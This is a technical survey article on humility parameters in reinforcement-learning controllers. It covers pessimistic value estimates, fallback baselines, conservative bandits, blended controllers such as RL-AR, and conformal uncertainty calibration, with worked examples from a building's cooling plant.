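# Humility parameters in reinforcement-learning controllers: cautious policy updates and checks before irreversible actions

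## What a humility parameter is and what it is meant to prevent

A humility parameter is an adjustable number that makes an automatic controller more cautious as its uncertainty grows. These controllers use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such a program tends to overrate actions it has seldom tried. The parameter counters this by discounting uncertain estimates, slowing the learning, or sending an uncertain action to be checked before it is carried out. The term covers a range of methods that control engineers, reinforcement-learning theorists and builders of software agents have developed, mostly under other names.

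### How the controller learns

The state of a large building's cooling plant at any moment includes its temperatures, its load and the weather outside. The plant's controller picks an action, such as lowering the water temperature by a degree. It then receives a reward, a number its designers have defined, such as the energy saved minus a penalty for overheated rooms. The controller's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the customary letters s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for the policy.

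Rewards often come late. Cooling the building at night uses energy immediately, but the benefit comes only in the afternoon, so the controller needs to predict the rewards that follow from an action. This prediction is called the value estimate, written Q(s, a). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, defines the quantity being estimated as the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

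In Q-learning, a standard method, the controller takes action a, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and forms a target: the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. It then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. Since the policy follows the estimates, new estimates can change the policy, and such a change is a policy update.

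Value estimates can be wrong because of chance, such as unexpected weather at a plant with ten years of records. They can also be wrong because of epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. For example, the plant's records are little help with a valve setting that nobody has ever used. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration, so that the controller learns efficiently about what it does not know. A humility parameter uses the same quantity to hold the controller back from actions that exploration methods of this general type would have it try.

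### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose ten actions are each worth 100, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten tends to be too high. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the action that looks best will appear to be worth, on average, 100 + 1.54 × 12, or about 118.

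The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, proves this briefly. Let k be the option the controller chooses, which has the highest estimate, and let m be the option that is truly best. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, and the true value of k is at most the true value of m. The shortfall of k (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the shortfall of m, which averages zero because the estimate for m is unbiased. So the average shortfall of k is never negative, and it is positive whenever the estimates could lead to a wrong choice.

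The size of the bias depends on how many actions compete and how close their values are. Rawat calculates that when all actions are equally good, the bias is 0.56 standard deviations for two actions, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for thirty-two. It shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest. With eight actions and noise of one unit, the bias falls from 1.42 to 0.67 if the best action leads by one unit. If the noise is only a quarter of a unit, the same lead almost eliminates the bias.

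Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse, a term that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Their correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment for three options as 0.85 standard deviations when the options' true values are equal, 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. A simulation error had made the original figures too small, with 0.22 in place of 0.54.

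*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) credits Sebastian Thrun and colleagues with first identifying the bias in reinforcement learning, where it also compounds because the learning target includes the maximum. If the estimate for the best action in the next state is 18 units too high and γ is 0.9, about 16 of those units pass into the target for the present state, and from there to the states before it. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolated the mechanism by adding noise with a mean of zero to the value estimates in the target. Q-learning settled on values above the true optimum, while SARSA, a related method that averages over the policy's own actions instead of taking the maximum, hardly changed. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate convergence rates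 for positive and negative errors and obtained the weaker guarantee for the positive ones. Lee compares upper bounds, so any given training run may not show the difference.

The ten-action example assumes that the controller knows every action equally well, which is seldom true. Suppose two actions are both worth 100, but the controller's estimate has an error of 3 for the one it has often tried and 12 for the one it has hardly tried. Each looks better half the time, but the estimate is too high by an average of 0.6 when the familiar action looks better and 9.3 when the unfamiliar one does. Most of the overconfidence is therefore about the actions the controller has tried least, which is a reason to use a correction that grows with uncertainty instead of subtracting the same amount from every estimate.

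### When there is no second try

Every action in the ten-action example is worth 100, so overestimating one does no harm. Overestimation lowers the return when it leads the controller to choose a worse action. For example, an action truly worth 90, estimated with a standard deviation of 12, will look better than one known to be worth 100 about one time in five.

If the plant can return to its old setting the next morning, such a mistake causes one day's shortfall and yields a measurement that lowers the estimate. Learning by trial depends on this correction. The controller tries an overrated action, receives less reward than it predicted, and stops ranking that action first. An irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo with the means and time available, prevents this correction. The measurement arrives too late to improve the decision, and the loss may include every later option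 that the action closed off. *Judgment Call* (Guterl, 2019) gives the example of a program that optimises a generator and pushes it past its breaking point to gain one more kilowatt-hour. Had the generator only run slightly too hot, the program could still have corrected the setting.

Designers can add caution while the controller learns or when it acts. During learning, they can lower uncertain value estimates used in the target, or limit how much one update can change the policy. When the controller acts, they can leave the policy unchanged and have the controller fall back on a baseline (a trusted alternative such as an older controller), or add a gate that holds certain actions until a person or program has checked them. Neither kind of caution replaces the other. Even with careful updates, a controller can meet a state unlike anything in its data and immediately act on a bad estimate.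 A strict gate doesn't stop the policy from getting worse during learning, and the only sign may be a rising number of rejected actions.

### The pessimistic value

The simplest humility parameter is a multiplier, β, on uncertainty. The controller ranks actions by their pessimistic value instead of their estimated value:

pessimistic value = value estimate − β × uncertainty

Suppose the baseline in the cooling plant, leaving everything as it is, has a known value of 100. Action A is a reversible change to a set-point, with an estimated value of 104 and an uncertainty of 3. Action B shuts down part of the plant, which nobody can undo that day, and has an estimated value of 110 and an uncertainty of 12.

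| β | Baseline | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 104 | 110 | B |
| 0.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 104 | B |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 98 | A |
| 1.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 92 | Baseline |

B and A tie when 110 − 12β = 104 − 3β, so β = 2/3. A ties with the baseline when 104 − 3β = 100, so β = 4/3. The controller therefore chooses B when β is below 2/3, chooses A when β is between 2/3 and 4/3, and leaves the plant alone when β is above 4/3. If the uncertainties are standard deviations of normal errors, then at β = 1 an action's true worth has about a 16 percent chance of being below its pessimistic value. Under the same assumption, B has a 20 percent chance of being worse than the baseline, and A has a 9 percent chance.

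Pessimism of this sort goes further than removing a bias. The statistical cure for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate towards what similar actions are usually worth, and to shrink the noisy estimates most. Suppose experience suggests that actions in this plant are worth about 100, give or take 6. Standard Bayesian arithmetic then pulls A from 104 to 103.2 and B from 110 to 102. A overtakes B without any β at all, but both stay above the baseline however large their errors are. Only an extra penalty makes the controller prefer the baseline, and that preference has a price: if the estimate of 104 is sound, declining A gives up 4 units on average. (Shrinkage has its own weakness, which is that it removes the bias only if the assumed range of values is right.)

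Some existing remedies for overestimation have an implicit β. Maxmin Q-learning, which *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* describes among several others, keeps several separate value estimates and uses the lowest, so the number of estimates plays the role of β. With two independent normal estimates, the lower one falls 0.56 standard deviations below the mean on average, and with three, the lowest falls 0.85 below.

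The formula does not account for irreversibility. B ranks below A because its uncertainty is 12, not because the shutdown will last all day. With an uncertainty of 3, B would rank above A at every β and above the baseline up to a β of 3.3. A designer who wants extra care with irreversible actions has to add it separately, through a larger β for those actions or through a gate. The formula's caution can also perpetuate itself. At β = 1.5, the controller never tries A, so it gathers no data on A, and the uncertainty that ruled A out never falls.

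### General Electric's Humble AI

General Electric (GE) applied a related idea to industrial control under the name Humble AI. Colin Parris, then head of software at GE's research centre, explained it to Guterl in September 2019 for an article on the company's own site. A learned model has a region of competence, such as the range of temperatures and pressures in which it is reliable. A model built in summer may be inaccurate in winter. When conditions leave the region, control returns to an older deterministic algorithm that sacrifices peak performance for predictability. TechTarget's *How GE uses a 'Humble AI' approach to manufacturing* adds Parris's principle that engineers should feed the model new data as it becomes available, so that the region grows. This addresses the problem of self-perpetuating caution, provided that the data come from somewhere other than the avoided actions.

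GE was running two pilots at the time. In a wind farm with two turbines, the software forecast the wind and adjusted the pitch of the blades. In gas turbines, it controlled the nozzles that mix air and fuel and regulated the pressure in the combustion chamber. GE's engineers saw energy output rise by 1 or 2 percent in both, and Parris expected commercial products by early 2020. The gain is evidence for the learned optimisation but not for the humility, since Guterl gives no figure for how often the old algorithm took over or what damage it averted. Two months later, also writing for GE, Kover (2019) reported in *Humble AI Takes A Curious Turn* a gain of a few tenths of a percent from newer models in sample sets, and acknowledged that switching a turbine to its safe mode can reduce output. The "curious" addition identifies which missing variables, such as extreme cold or heavy snow, would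 improve a model whose confidence has dropped.

The patents describe the mechanism in more detail. GE filed the first in December 2018, before the publicity. The published application, *Method and system for competence monitoring and contiguous learning for control* (2020), lists unfamiliar input conditions and abrupt changes in the data as problems for learned controllers. In the granted version, Virani and Srivastav (2021) count a model as competent only if it passes two tests in sequence. The software first checks whether the next input lies inside the competent region. If it does, the model produces an output, and the software compares the uncertainty of that output with a threshold.

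With an uncertainty threshold of 5, the cooling plant would accept A and refuse B no matter how good B looked. When a multiplier sets the penalty, as in the pessimistic value, a high enough estimate can always outweigh it, and overestimation produces high estimates. Slides by Dunsdon (2019), in *AI/ML Applications in aviation*, from GE's aviation business, take an approach closer to the threshold. They present Humble AI as optimisation under a competence constraint, with a "robust baseline" for when no setting satisfies the constraint.

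A second patent, by Virani, Evans and colleagues (2021), *Systems and methods for continuous machine learning based control of wind turbines*, uses one measure of competence to guide both acting and learning. The controller first runs the turbine through a series of test settings and builds a model from the results. In operation, competence is high when incoming measurements resemble the training data. When it falls below a threshold, the controller stops using the model and adopts a baseline set-point, keeps the previous one, or switches to another control method. It also starts to repair the model, using data from other turbines that have operated in similar conditions or a new round of tests. Reinforcement learning appears in this patent only as one possible way to choose the test settings, so Humble AI is better described as related to reinforcement-learning methods than as one of them.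 The patents describe designs and do not report performance.

The fullest public account of later work is *PMDT* (Goldfarb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a project for the US energy research agency ARPA-E. It covers diagnosis in nuclear power rather than control, and describes "health twins", models that detect faults in components such as pumps and control-rod drives. Where there is strong evidence that a model is competent, its prediction can go to an automated process; where the evidence is weak, the case goes to an expert.

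The project set two levels of targets. At the first level, ordinary models were to catch at least 82 percent of faults with a false-positive rate of no more than 5 percent; at the second, 88 percent with no more than 2 percent. With Humble AI, the targets were 92 and 4 percent at the first level, and 99 and 0.5 percent at the second. The team also used a cost calculator to estimate a saving of up to 38 percent on fixed operating and maintenance costs. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that such models can meet the first-level targets, although full validation would need data from the reactor itself, which did not yet exist. The models easily reached the second-level target for catching faults, but keeping false positives low in realistic conditions was harder. The planned demonstration on a deployed system did not take place because the team could not get access to the operator's monitoring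 system.

Other groups use different terms for similar devices. *CAML*, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, develops "competency-aware" machine learning. A patent application by Pilly, Ketz and Howard (2021) describes an autonomous system that keeps control while a competency metric or an experience metric stays above a minimum, and raises an alert when either falls below it. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) gives a drone a measure of "doubt"; a comparison planner without one crashed in 11 of 45 flights. Outside the field of control, *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tests the "epistemic humility" of language-model agents by giving them conflicting information and scoring whether they identify the conflict, try to resolve it with a new tool call, and report any remaining doubt.

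## Choosing the baseline to fall back on

In the cooling-plant example, the baseline had a known value of 100. In practice this value is also an estimate, and it is least reliable in the rare conditions that make a controller fall back. Falling back during a heat wave doesn't help if the baseline fails in those conditions.

Most designs use an older controller that engineers have verified, a human mentor, a previous policy, or no action at all.

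| Baseline | What must be true for it to be safe | Cost in performance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven deterministic controller | Its model matches the plant, and it takes over while recovery is still possible | Whatever the learned policy had gained | The plant drifts from the model, or the handover comes too late |
| Human mentor | The person is present, sees the right readings and can react in time | Staff time and delay | Events move too fast, or the situation is new to the person too |
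| Previous policy | It is safe in today's conditions, even in states it would not reach by itself | The newer policy's improvements | It meets an unfamiliar state, or shares the newer policy's errors |
| Doing nothing | The system stays safe without correction until someone acts | Little in a stable system, a great deal in an unstable one | Disturbances build up |

### Controllers, mentors and earlier policies

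Control engineers often pair a complex controller with a simple, verified one, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the simple controller from a linear approximation of the system. It calculates a feedback rule and a region of states where that rule keeps the system within its limits. The complex controller runs until the state nears the edge of the region, and then the simple one takes over. The safety proof covers the approximation, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the two agree. General Electric's Humble AI likewise uses an older algorithm as its fallback.

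A fallback of this kind can also slow learning. Cao and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole. Their fallback steered the cart to the centre of its track, while the learner's target lay 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. When control switched abruptly between the learner and the fallback, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and learning stalled. While the fallback acts, the learner gets little data on what its own action would have done.

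*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference value for agents with a human mentor, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. It is the expected performance of an agent that delegates every decision to the mentor. Formal guarantees for agents that ask for help are often relative to the mentor's performance, so they guarantee little if the mentor performs badly. A human mentor is also too slow for some controllers. A person can approve an insulin dose every ten minutes but cannot steer a machine that needs 60 commands a second.

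A previous policy is an attractive baseline because it is already available and has a good record. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions such a policy must meet. Its method, SOOPER, falls back on a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. The method assumes that this policy keeps the expected cost (a score for harm, separate from the reward) within a budget under every model of the system that is plausible given the initial knowledge. This must hold in all states, including those that only the new policy would visit.

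At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come if the learner acts once and the old policy then takes over. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the forecast is 12 plus an uncertainty penalty of 5. The total of 27 is over budget, so the old policy acts instead. Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the old policy, which is what staying with that policy would have cost. The budget limits expected cost and does not rule out any particular event. The authors leave stronger guarantees about particular states to future work. (An anchor uses an earlier policy differently, as a fixed point that training penalises the new policy for leaving.)

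### When doing nothing is the harmful choice

Doing nothing needs no model or maintenance, and it may be the right choice for the cooling plant on a mild day. But "doing nothing" can mean holding the last setting, sending a command of zero or cutting the power, and these can have very different effects on a hot afternoon.

Doing nothing can be a dangerous fallback on a power grid, because supply and demand change all day and an operator has to keep rerouting power so that no line overloads. Researchers use a do-nothing agent as a yardstick, and it defines a score of zero on a common benchmark, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the simulations of *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), that agent kept a small network with five connection points running for about 10 percent of the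 possible time steps, while every other agent achieved optimal performance. On a network with 14 connection points, the do-nothing agent lasted 18 percent of the time, and 4.3 percent when a simulated opponent attacked the grid.

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) counts completed days instead. With the network intact, doing nothing completed 59.8 percent of days and a rule-based controller completed all of them. With unplanned line outages, the figures fell to 46.6 and 92.4 percent. The researchers had designed the rule-based controller for an intact network, so they fell back on a simpler one during each outage.

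The same problem arises in research on side effects, where designers penalise an agent for changing the world relative to what would have happened without it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that inaction is not always a safe policy, and *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve. Inaction can also be a poor point of comparison. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent penalised for departing from that outcome may take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of from the start, removes the incentive to put the vase back.

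### How much a controller may risk: conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, asked how much a controller can experiment without falling far behind its baseline. They studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Their constraint applies at every step t:

total reward up to step t ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned up to step t

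Here α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may put at risk. A smaller α means more caution, so α is an inverse humility parameter.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 per step and α is 0.05. The constraint requires an average of at least 95, so each baseline step adds a surplus of 5. A trial that earns nothing falls 95 short, so the learner must first take 95 / 5 = 19 baseline steps. After those steps and one failed trial, the total is 1,900, exactly 95 percent of the 2,000 that the baseline would have earned. In general, the learner needs (1 − α)/α baseline steps before such a trial, which is 9 steps for an α of 0.1 and 99 for an α of 0.01. If the learner is confident that the trial will earn at least 60, the shortfall is at most 35 and it needs only 7 steps.

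The simplest algorithm, BudgetFirst, starts by playing the baseline until it has enough budget to cover the worst-case loss for the whole run. If a standard learning algorithm could lose 10,000 in total, BudgetFirst plays the baseline for 2,000 steps before trying anything else. Conservative UCB, which Wu and colleagues propose as an alternative, builds its budget over the course of the run. At each step it picks the option whose reward could plausibly be highest, then calculates the lowest plausible budget that would remain after trying it. If that figure is negative, it plays the baseline instead.

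Wu and colleagues compared BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB by regret, the reward lost relative to always picking the best option. BudgetFirst multiplies the regret of ordinary learning, whereas Conservative UCB adds a term proportional to 1/α. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a later algorithm of this family can be too cautious in practice, often playing the baseline for a very long time before it explores, partly because it underestimates its budget.

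Banking has a weakness where damage is permanent. Wu and colleagues assume that no option has a negative expected reward. If a trial could wreck a compressor, for a loss of 10,000, the constraint would allow it once 2,019 baseline steps had banked enough to cover the 10,095 at risk. A bandit problem also has no changing state, so no action can close off later options. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint that applies in every round. With the numbers above, each action would have to be worth at least 95 by itself, and the learner could never use banked reward to cover a riskier one.

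### Blending state by state: RL-AR

Conservative bandits switch between the learner and the baseline. When actions are quantities, such as a dose or a valve position, a controller can also mix the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL-AR, which sets the mixture separately for each state.

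At every step, two controllers each propose an action. The first, the safety regulariser, uses model predictive control. It forecasts the system's behaviour with an estimated model and searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that keeps every forecast state within the safety limits. It proposes the first action of that sequence and plans again at the next step. The second is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which learns from the real system. A small neural network then supplies a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, which the paper writes as β:

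action = w(s) × regulariser's action + (1 − w(s)) × learner's action

If the regulariser proposes 2 units of insulin and the learner proposes 6, the patient receives 2.004 units when the regulariser's weight w is 0.999 and 4 units when w is 0.5.

Training begins with w at 0.999 or more in every state. After each step, the software stores the result and draws a random batch of past steps. It uses the batch to update the value estimates, then the learner's policy, and finally w, which it adjusts to raise the estimated value of the blended action. It uses the lower of two value estimates to limit overestimation. States that appear often in the stored data affect w most, so w tends to fall there first and stay near 1 elsewhere.

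RL-AR does not measure its uncertainty. It is cautious in rare states because it has little data there to change the weight w, and a neural network may generalize a low w from familiar states to similar but unfamiliar ones.

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in four simulations: controlling blood glucose with insulin alone, controlling it with insulin and glucagon, running a chemical reactor, and balancing a pole on a cart. The failures are averages over five runs, and a return closer to zero is better.

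| | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in first 100 episodes: RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures: regulariser alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures: learner alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Return after training: RL-AR | −1.37 | −3.60 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Return: regulariser alone | −4.55 | −7.60 | −8.78 | −1.54 |
| Return: learner alone | −1.51 | −7.43 | −1.74 | −0.24 |

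The regulariser never failed when used alone, and the blend kept that safety while matching or beating the learner's return in most tasks.

Tian and colleagues report that RL-AR stayed safe with mismatches of more than 60 percent between the estimated model and the actual system, but only some parameters differed that much. In the insulin task, one rate was 0.005 in the simulated patient and 0.0142 in the model, a difference of 65 percent. In the reactor, the two altered parameters differed by only 5 and 10 percent. Tian and colleagues also varied two parameters of the insulin task over a wide range, and failures appeared only when both fell to three-eighths or less of the model's values. In the most extreme combinations, all 100 episodes failed. They attribute every failure to the regulariser's misleading model.

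The convergence proof shows that w falls to zero and the blend becomes the optimal policy, assuming that each state has a single best policy and that the learner finds it. A separate proof shows that each update of w improves performance, but it applies to the tabular case, in which the software stores a separate value for every state, and the experiments used neural networks. Neither proof bounds the chance of a failure. Once w reaches zero, the baseline has no influence, which is awkward for a humility device because RL-AR has to relearn caution from new data if the plant later changes.

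### Tying the blend to a safety margin

Cao and colleagues tested a blend modelled partly on RL-AR, in which the weight follows expected reward. It had no safety violations in the insulin task, but averaged 40 violations in cart-pole, 961 with a four-legged robot and more than 47,000 with a simulated drone. The fallback was a linear feedback rule instead of model predictive control, so this was not a direct test of RL-AR. Cao and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

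That method, AutoSafe, makes the weight depend on how close the system is to danger. The derivation applies the pessimistic-value formula to the safety margin instead of the reward. Suppose the learner's action leaves an expected margin of 2 with an uncertainty of 3, and the fallback's action leaves a margin of 4. With β = 1, the learner's pessimistic margin is −1, and a weight of 0.2 on the fallback raises the blended margin to zero. With β = 2, the learner's pessimistic margin is −4, and the weight must be 0.5.

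Cao and colleagues considered such uncertainty estimates unreliable during learning, so the working version of AutoSafe leaves them out. Its weight rises along a curve from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at the edge, and the controller learns only the curve's steepness. AutoSafe had no violations in any of the four simulated tasks. It also earned the highest return with the drone and the robot, although abrupt switching did slightly better in the insulin task. On a physical cart-pole, it improved over three runs while keeping the system safe. An unfamiliar state in the middle of the safe region would still get almost no extra caution, a case RL-AR's weight is meant to cover.

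Neither method suits every action. A controller that steers halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right will hit it, and a plant cannot partly execute a shutdown. Decisions like these need a switch or a gate.

### Testing a baseline before relying on it

A clean record can be weak evidence. The insulin simulation starts each episode from the same steady state and delivers the same meal, so a deterministic regulariser repeats nearly the same episode every time. Its 500 episodes without failure amount to little more than one test. A more informative procedure would vary the conditions:

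1. Define failure, and how long the baseline has to prevent it. For the cooling plant, this might mean keeping every room below 27 °C for the four hours it takes an engineer to arrive.
2. Start from the states in which handovers happen. Run the learned policy in a simulator, save each state that triggers the fallback, and start the baseline there, with temperatures already rising and earlier commands still taking effect.
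3. Change the plant until the baseline fails. Vary parameters in pairs, as Tian and colleagues did, and compare the point of failure with the range that real equipment shows. If the two are close, trigger the fallback earlier or choose another baseline.
4. Add the faults that would cause a handover, such as a broken sensor, a lost connection or extreme weather. Check whether the baseline relies on the same sensor or model as the policy it replaces.
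5. Run the other candidates, including doing nothing, from the same states. The best fallback may differ from one state to another.
6. Do enough independent runs. With no failures in 300, the failure rate is below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence; a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Count unusual conditions separately, because ordinary days would hide their failures in an average.
7. Rehearse the handover on the real system in mild conditions, and repeat the tests whenever the equipment or the trigger changes. Decide beforehand who or what takes over if the baseline also starts to fail.

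## Measuring how unsure the controller is

In the cooling-plant example, adjusting a set-point had an uncertainty of 3 and shutting down part of the plant had an uncertainty of 12. The pessimistic value subtracts β times the uncertainty, so any error in these figures changes how cautious the controller is. If the shutdown's uncertainty were really 24, a β of 1 would subtract only half of what the designer intended. An uncertainty estimate should be larger where the controller's errors tend to be larger, and it should also have the right scale, which an estimator can get wrong even when it ranks actions correctly.

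### Ensembles, posteriors and distance from past data

An ensemble is a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere. If five models give the set-point change values of 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, the mean estimate is 104 and the standard deviation is about 3. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists substitutes that need less computation, such as running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. None of these methods can detect an error that all the models share.

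A Bayesian controller starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible model of the plant, and revises it into a posterior as data arrive. If every plausible model gives a pump a 50 percent chance of starting, the outcome is uncertain only because of chance. If instead half the models predict that the pump will certainly start and half that it certainly won't, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and one trial would remove it.

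Ma and Lee measure this kind of disagreement, but part of their analysis uses a simpler figure, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the controller has tried an action in a given state. This figure is 0.5 after 4 trials and 0.1 after 100. In *Improving Plasticity in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025) train a single network to estimate both uncertainty due to chance and epistemic uncertainty. They add a multiple of the total uncertainty to their estimates to encourage exploration.

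A posterior is reliable only if the prior includes a model close to the truth. A controller that assumes a straight-line relation between valve position and flow will grow more certain of the best straight line, even if the true relation is a curve. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that Bayesian predictors rest on many assumptions that are unverifiable or wrong.

A third approach measures how far the current state is from past data, much as General Electric's competence test does, and doesn't use the value estimate. The designer scores how unusual each past state is and sets a threshold that, for example, only 5 percent of ordinary states would exceed. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will catch dangerous states. Distance is also a poor guide to error when the cause doesn't show up in the measurements. For example, a worn valve can make a prediction wrong while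 every reading looks normal.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the scale of an uncertainty estimate by comparing past predictions with what actually happened. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that works with any of the estimates above. With nine past actions in the cooling plant, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside records that the model did not learn from. Each needs a predicted value, an uncertainty estimate and the actual result.
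2. Divide the size of each error by the uncertainty estimate. If the model predicted 104 with an uncertainty of 3 and the result was 98, the score is 6 / 3 = 2.
3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1.
4. Choose how often the interval should contain the result, such as 80 percent. Multiply this by the number of records plus one, and round up: 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth-smallest score, 2.0, is the multiplier.
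5. For a new action, add and subtract the multiplier times the uncertainty. The shutdown, with an estimate of 110 and an uncertainty of 12, gets an interval from 86 to 134.

The lower end, 86, is the pessimistic value at β = 2, so the designer has derived β from a chosen error rate. At this β the controller does not act on the plant. A designer who cares only about overestimates can omit the absolute value in step 2 and use the estimate minus the result as the score.

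The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because larger past errors produce a larger multiplier. But nine records are very few. The multiplier for 90 percent coverage would be 3.1, and there would be none for 95 percent, which requires the tenth-smallest of nine scores. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 records. With that many, the true coverage of a 90 percent interval is usually between 88 and 92 percent.

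The guarantee also holds only on average. If set-point changes make up 90 percent of the records and shutdowns 10 percent, the intervals could be right for every set-point change, wrong for every shutdown, and still reach 90 percent coverage. Calculating a separate multiplier for shutdowns solves this, but only if the records contain enough of them.

The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration records. This assumption fails when conditions change, so a multiplier from summer data has no guarantee in winter. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for gradual drift. If the old and new distributions differ by 0.05 in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), 90 percent coverage can fall to about 80 percent. *C-GRPO* (2026) tested such a change with a language model calibrated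 on school mathematics problems, and reports coverage above the theoretical lower bound even on much harder science questions. But that bound falls as new questions become less like the calibration problems, so coverage can stay above it and still miss the 88 percent target.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that updating a policy changes the states it visits, so a threshold based on the old policy's data is not directly valid for the new one. The paper adds a margin to account for the difference between the two policies.

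According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), choosing a policy by its conformal intervals favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate, which is the optimizer's curse again, and invalidates the guarantee. Their remedy starts with records from a safe policy and gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. If the safe policy made a certain set-point change 10 percent of the time and the new one would make it 30 percent of the time, each record of that change counts three times. The method then searches outwards from the safe policy and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit. These weights can be calculated because the controller's action probabilities are known exactly, but the method assumes that the plant stays the same.

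### Learning to be cautious without a specified safe action

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble to make an agent cautious without telling it which actions were safe. The agent learns from rewards in familiar situations, then has to act in new ones with no further feedback. Many reward functions fit the familiar data equally well but disagree about the new situations, so the researchers trained an ensemble of neural networks, each a candidate reward function.

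The algorithm repeatedly draws N candidates at random, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k. When k equals N, the policy does well on average. As k/N shrinks, the policy is adjusted for worse cases, so a smaller k/N means more humility.

In one task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching action. An eleventh action, asking for help, always earns 0.25. Suppose the agent sees a picture of a boot, and five candidates predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0 for answering "7". The average is 0.36, so an agent that uses the average answers "7". An agent with k = 2 and N = 5 uses only the two lowest of the five predictions, which are both 0, so it asks for help.

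After training on digits, the most cautious version (k = 1, N = 20) asked for help with 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters when it computed a policy for each image separately. An agent using the ordinary reward estimate asked 46 times less often on clothing and 69 times less often on letters. On familiar digits, the cautious agent asked for help less than 2 percent of the time. When it had to find one policy for all the new images together, it asked for help with only 29 percent of clothing images and at most 6 percent of letters, because the k worst candidates for the whole set were not the worst for each image.

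Other tasks had no action that was always safe. In one, higher-numbered answers earned more when right and lost more when wrong, and the cautious agents shifted towards lower-numbered answers when they saw clothing. In another, help was available only when a signal was on, and asking for it at other times carried the largest penalty. The cautious agents often asked when the signal was on and never when it was off.

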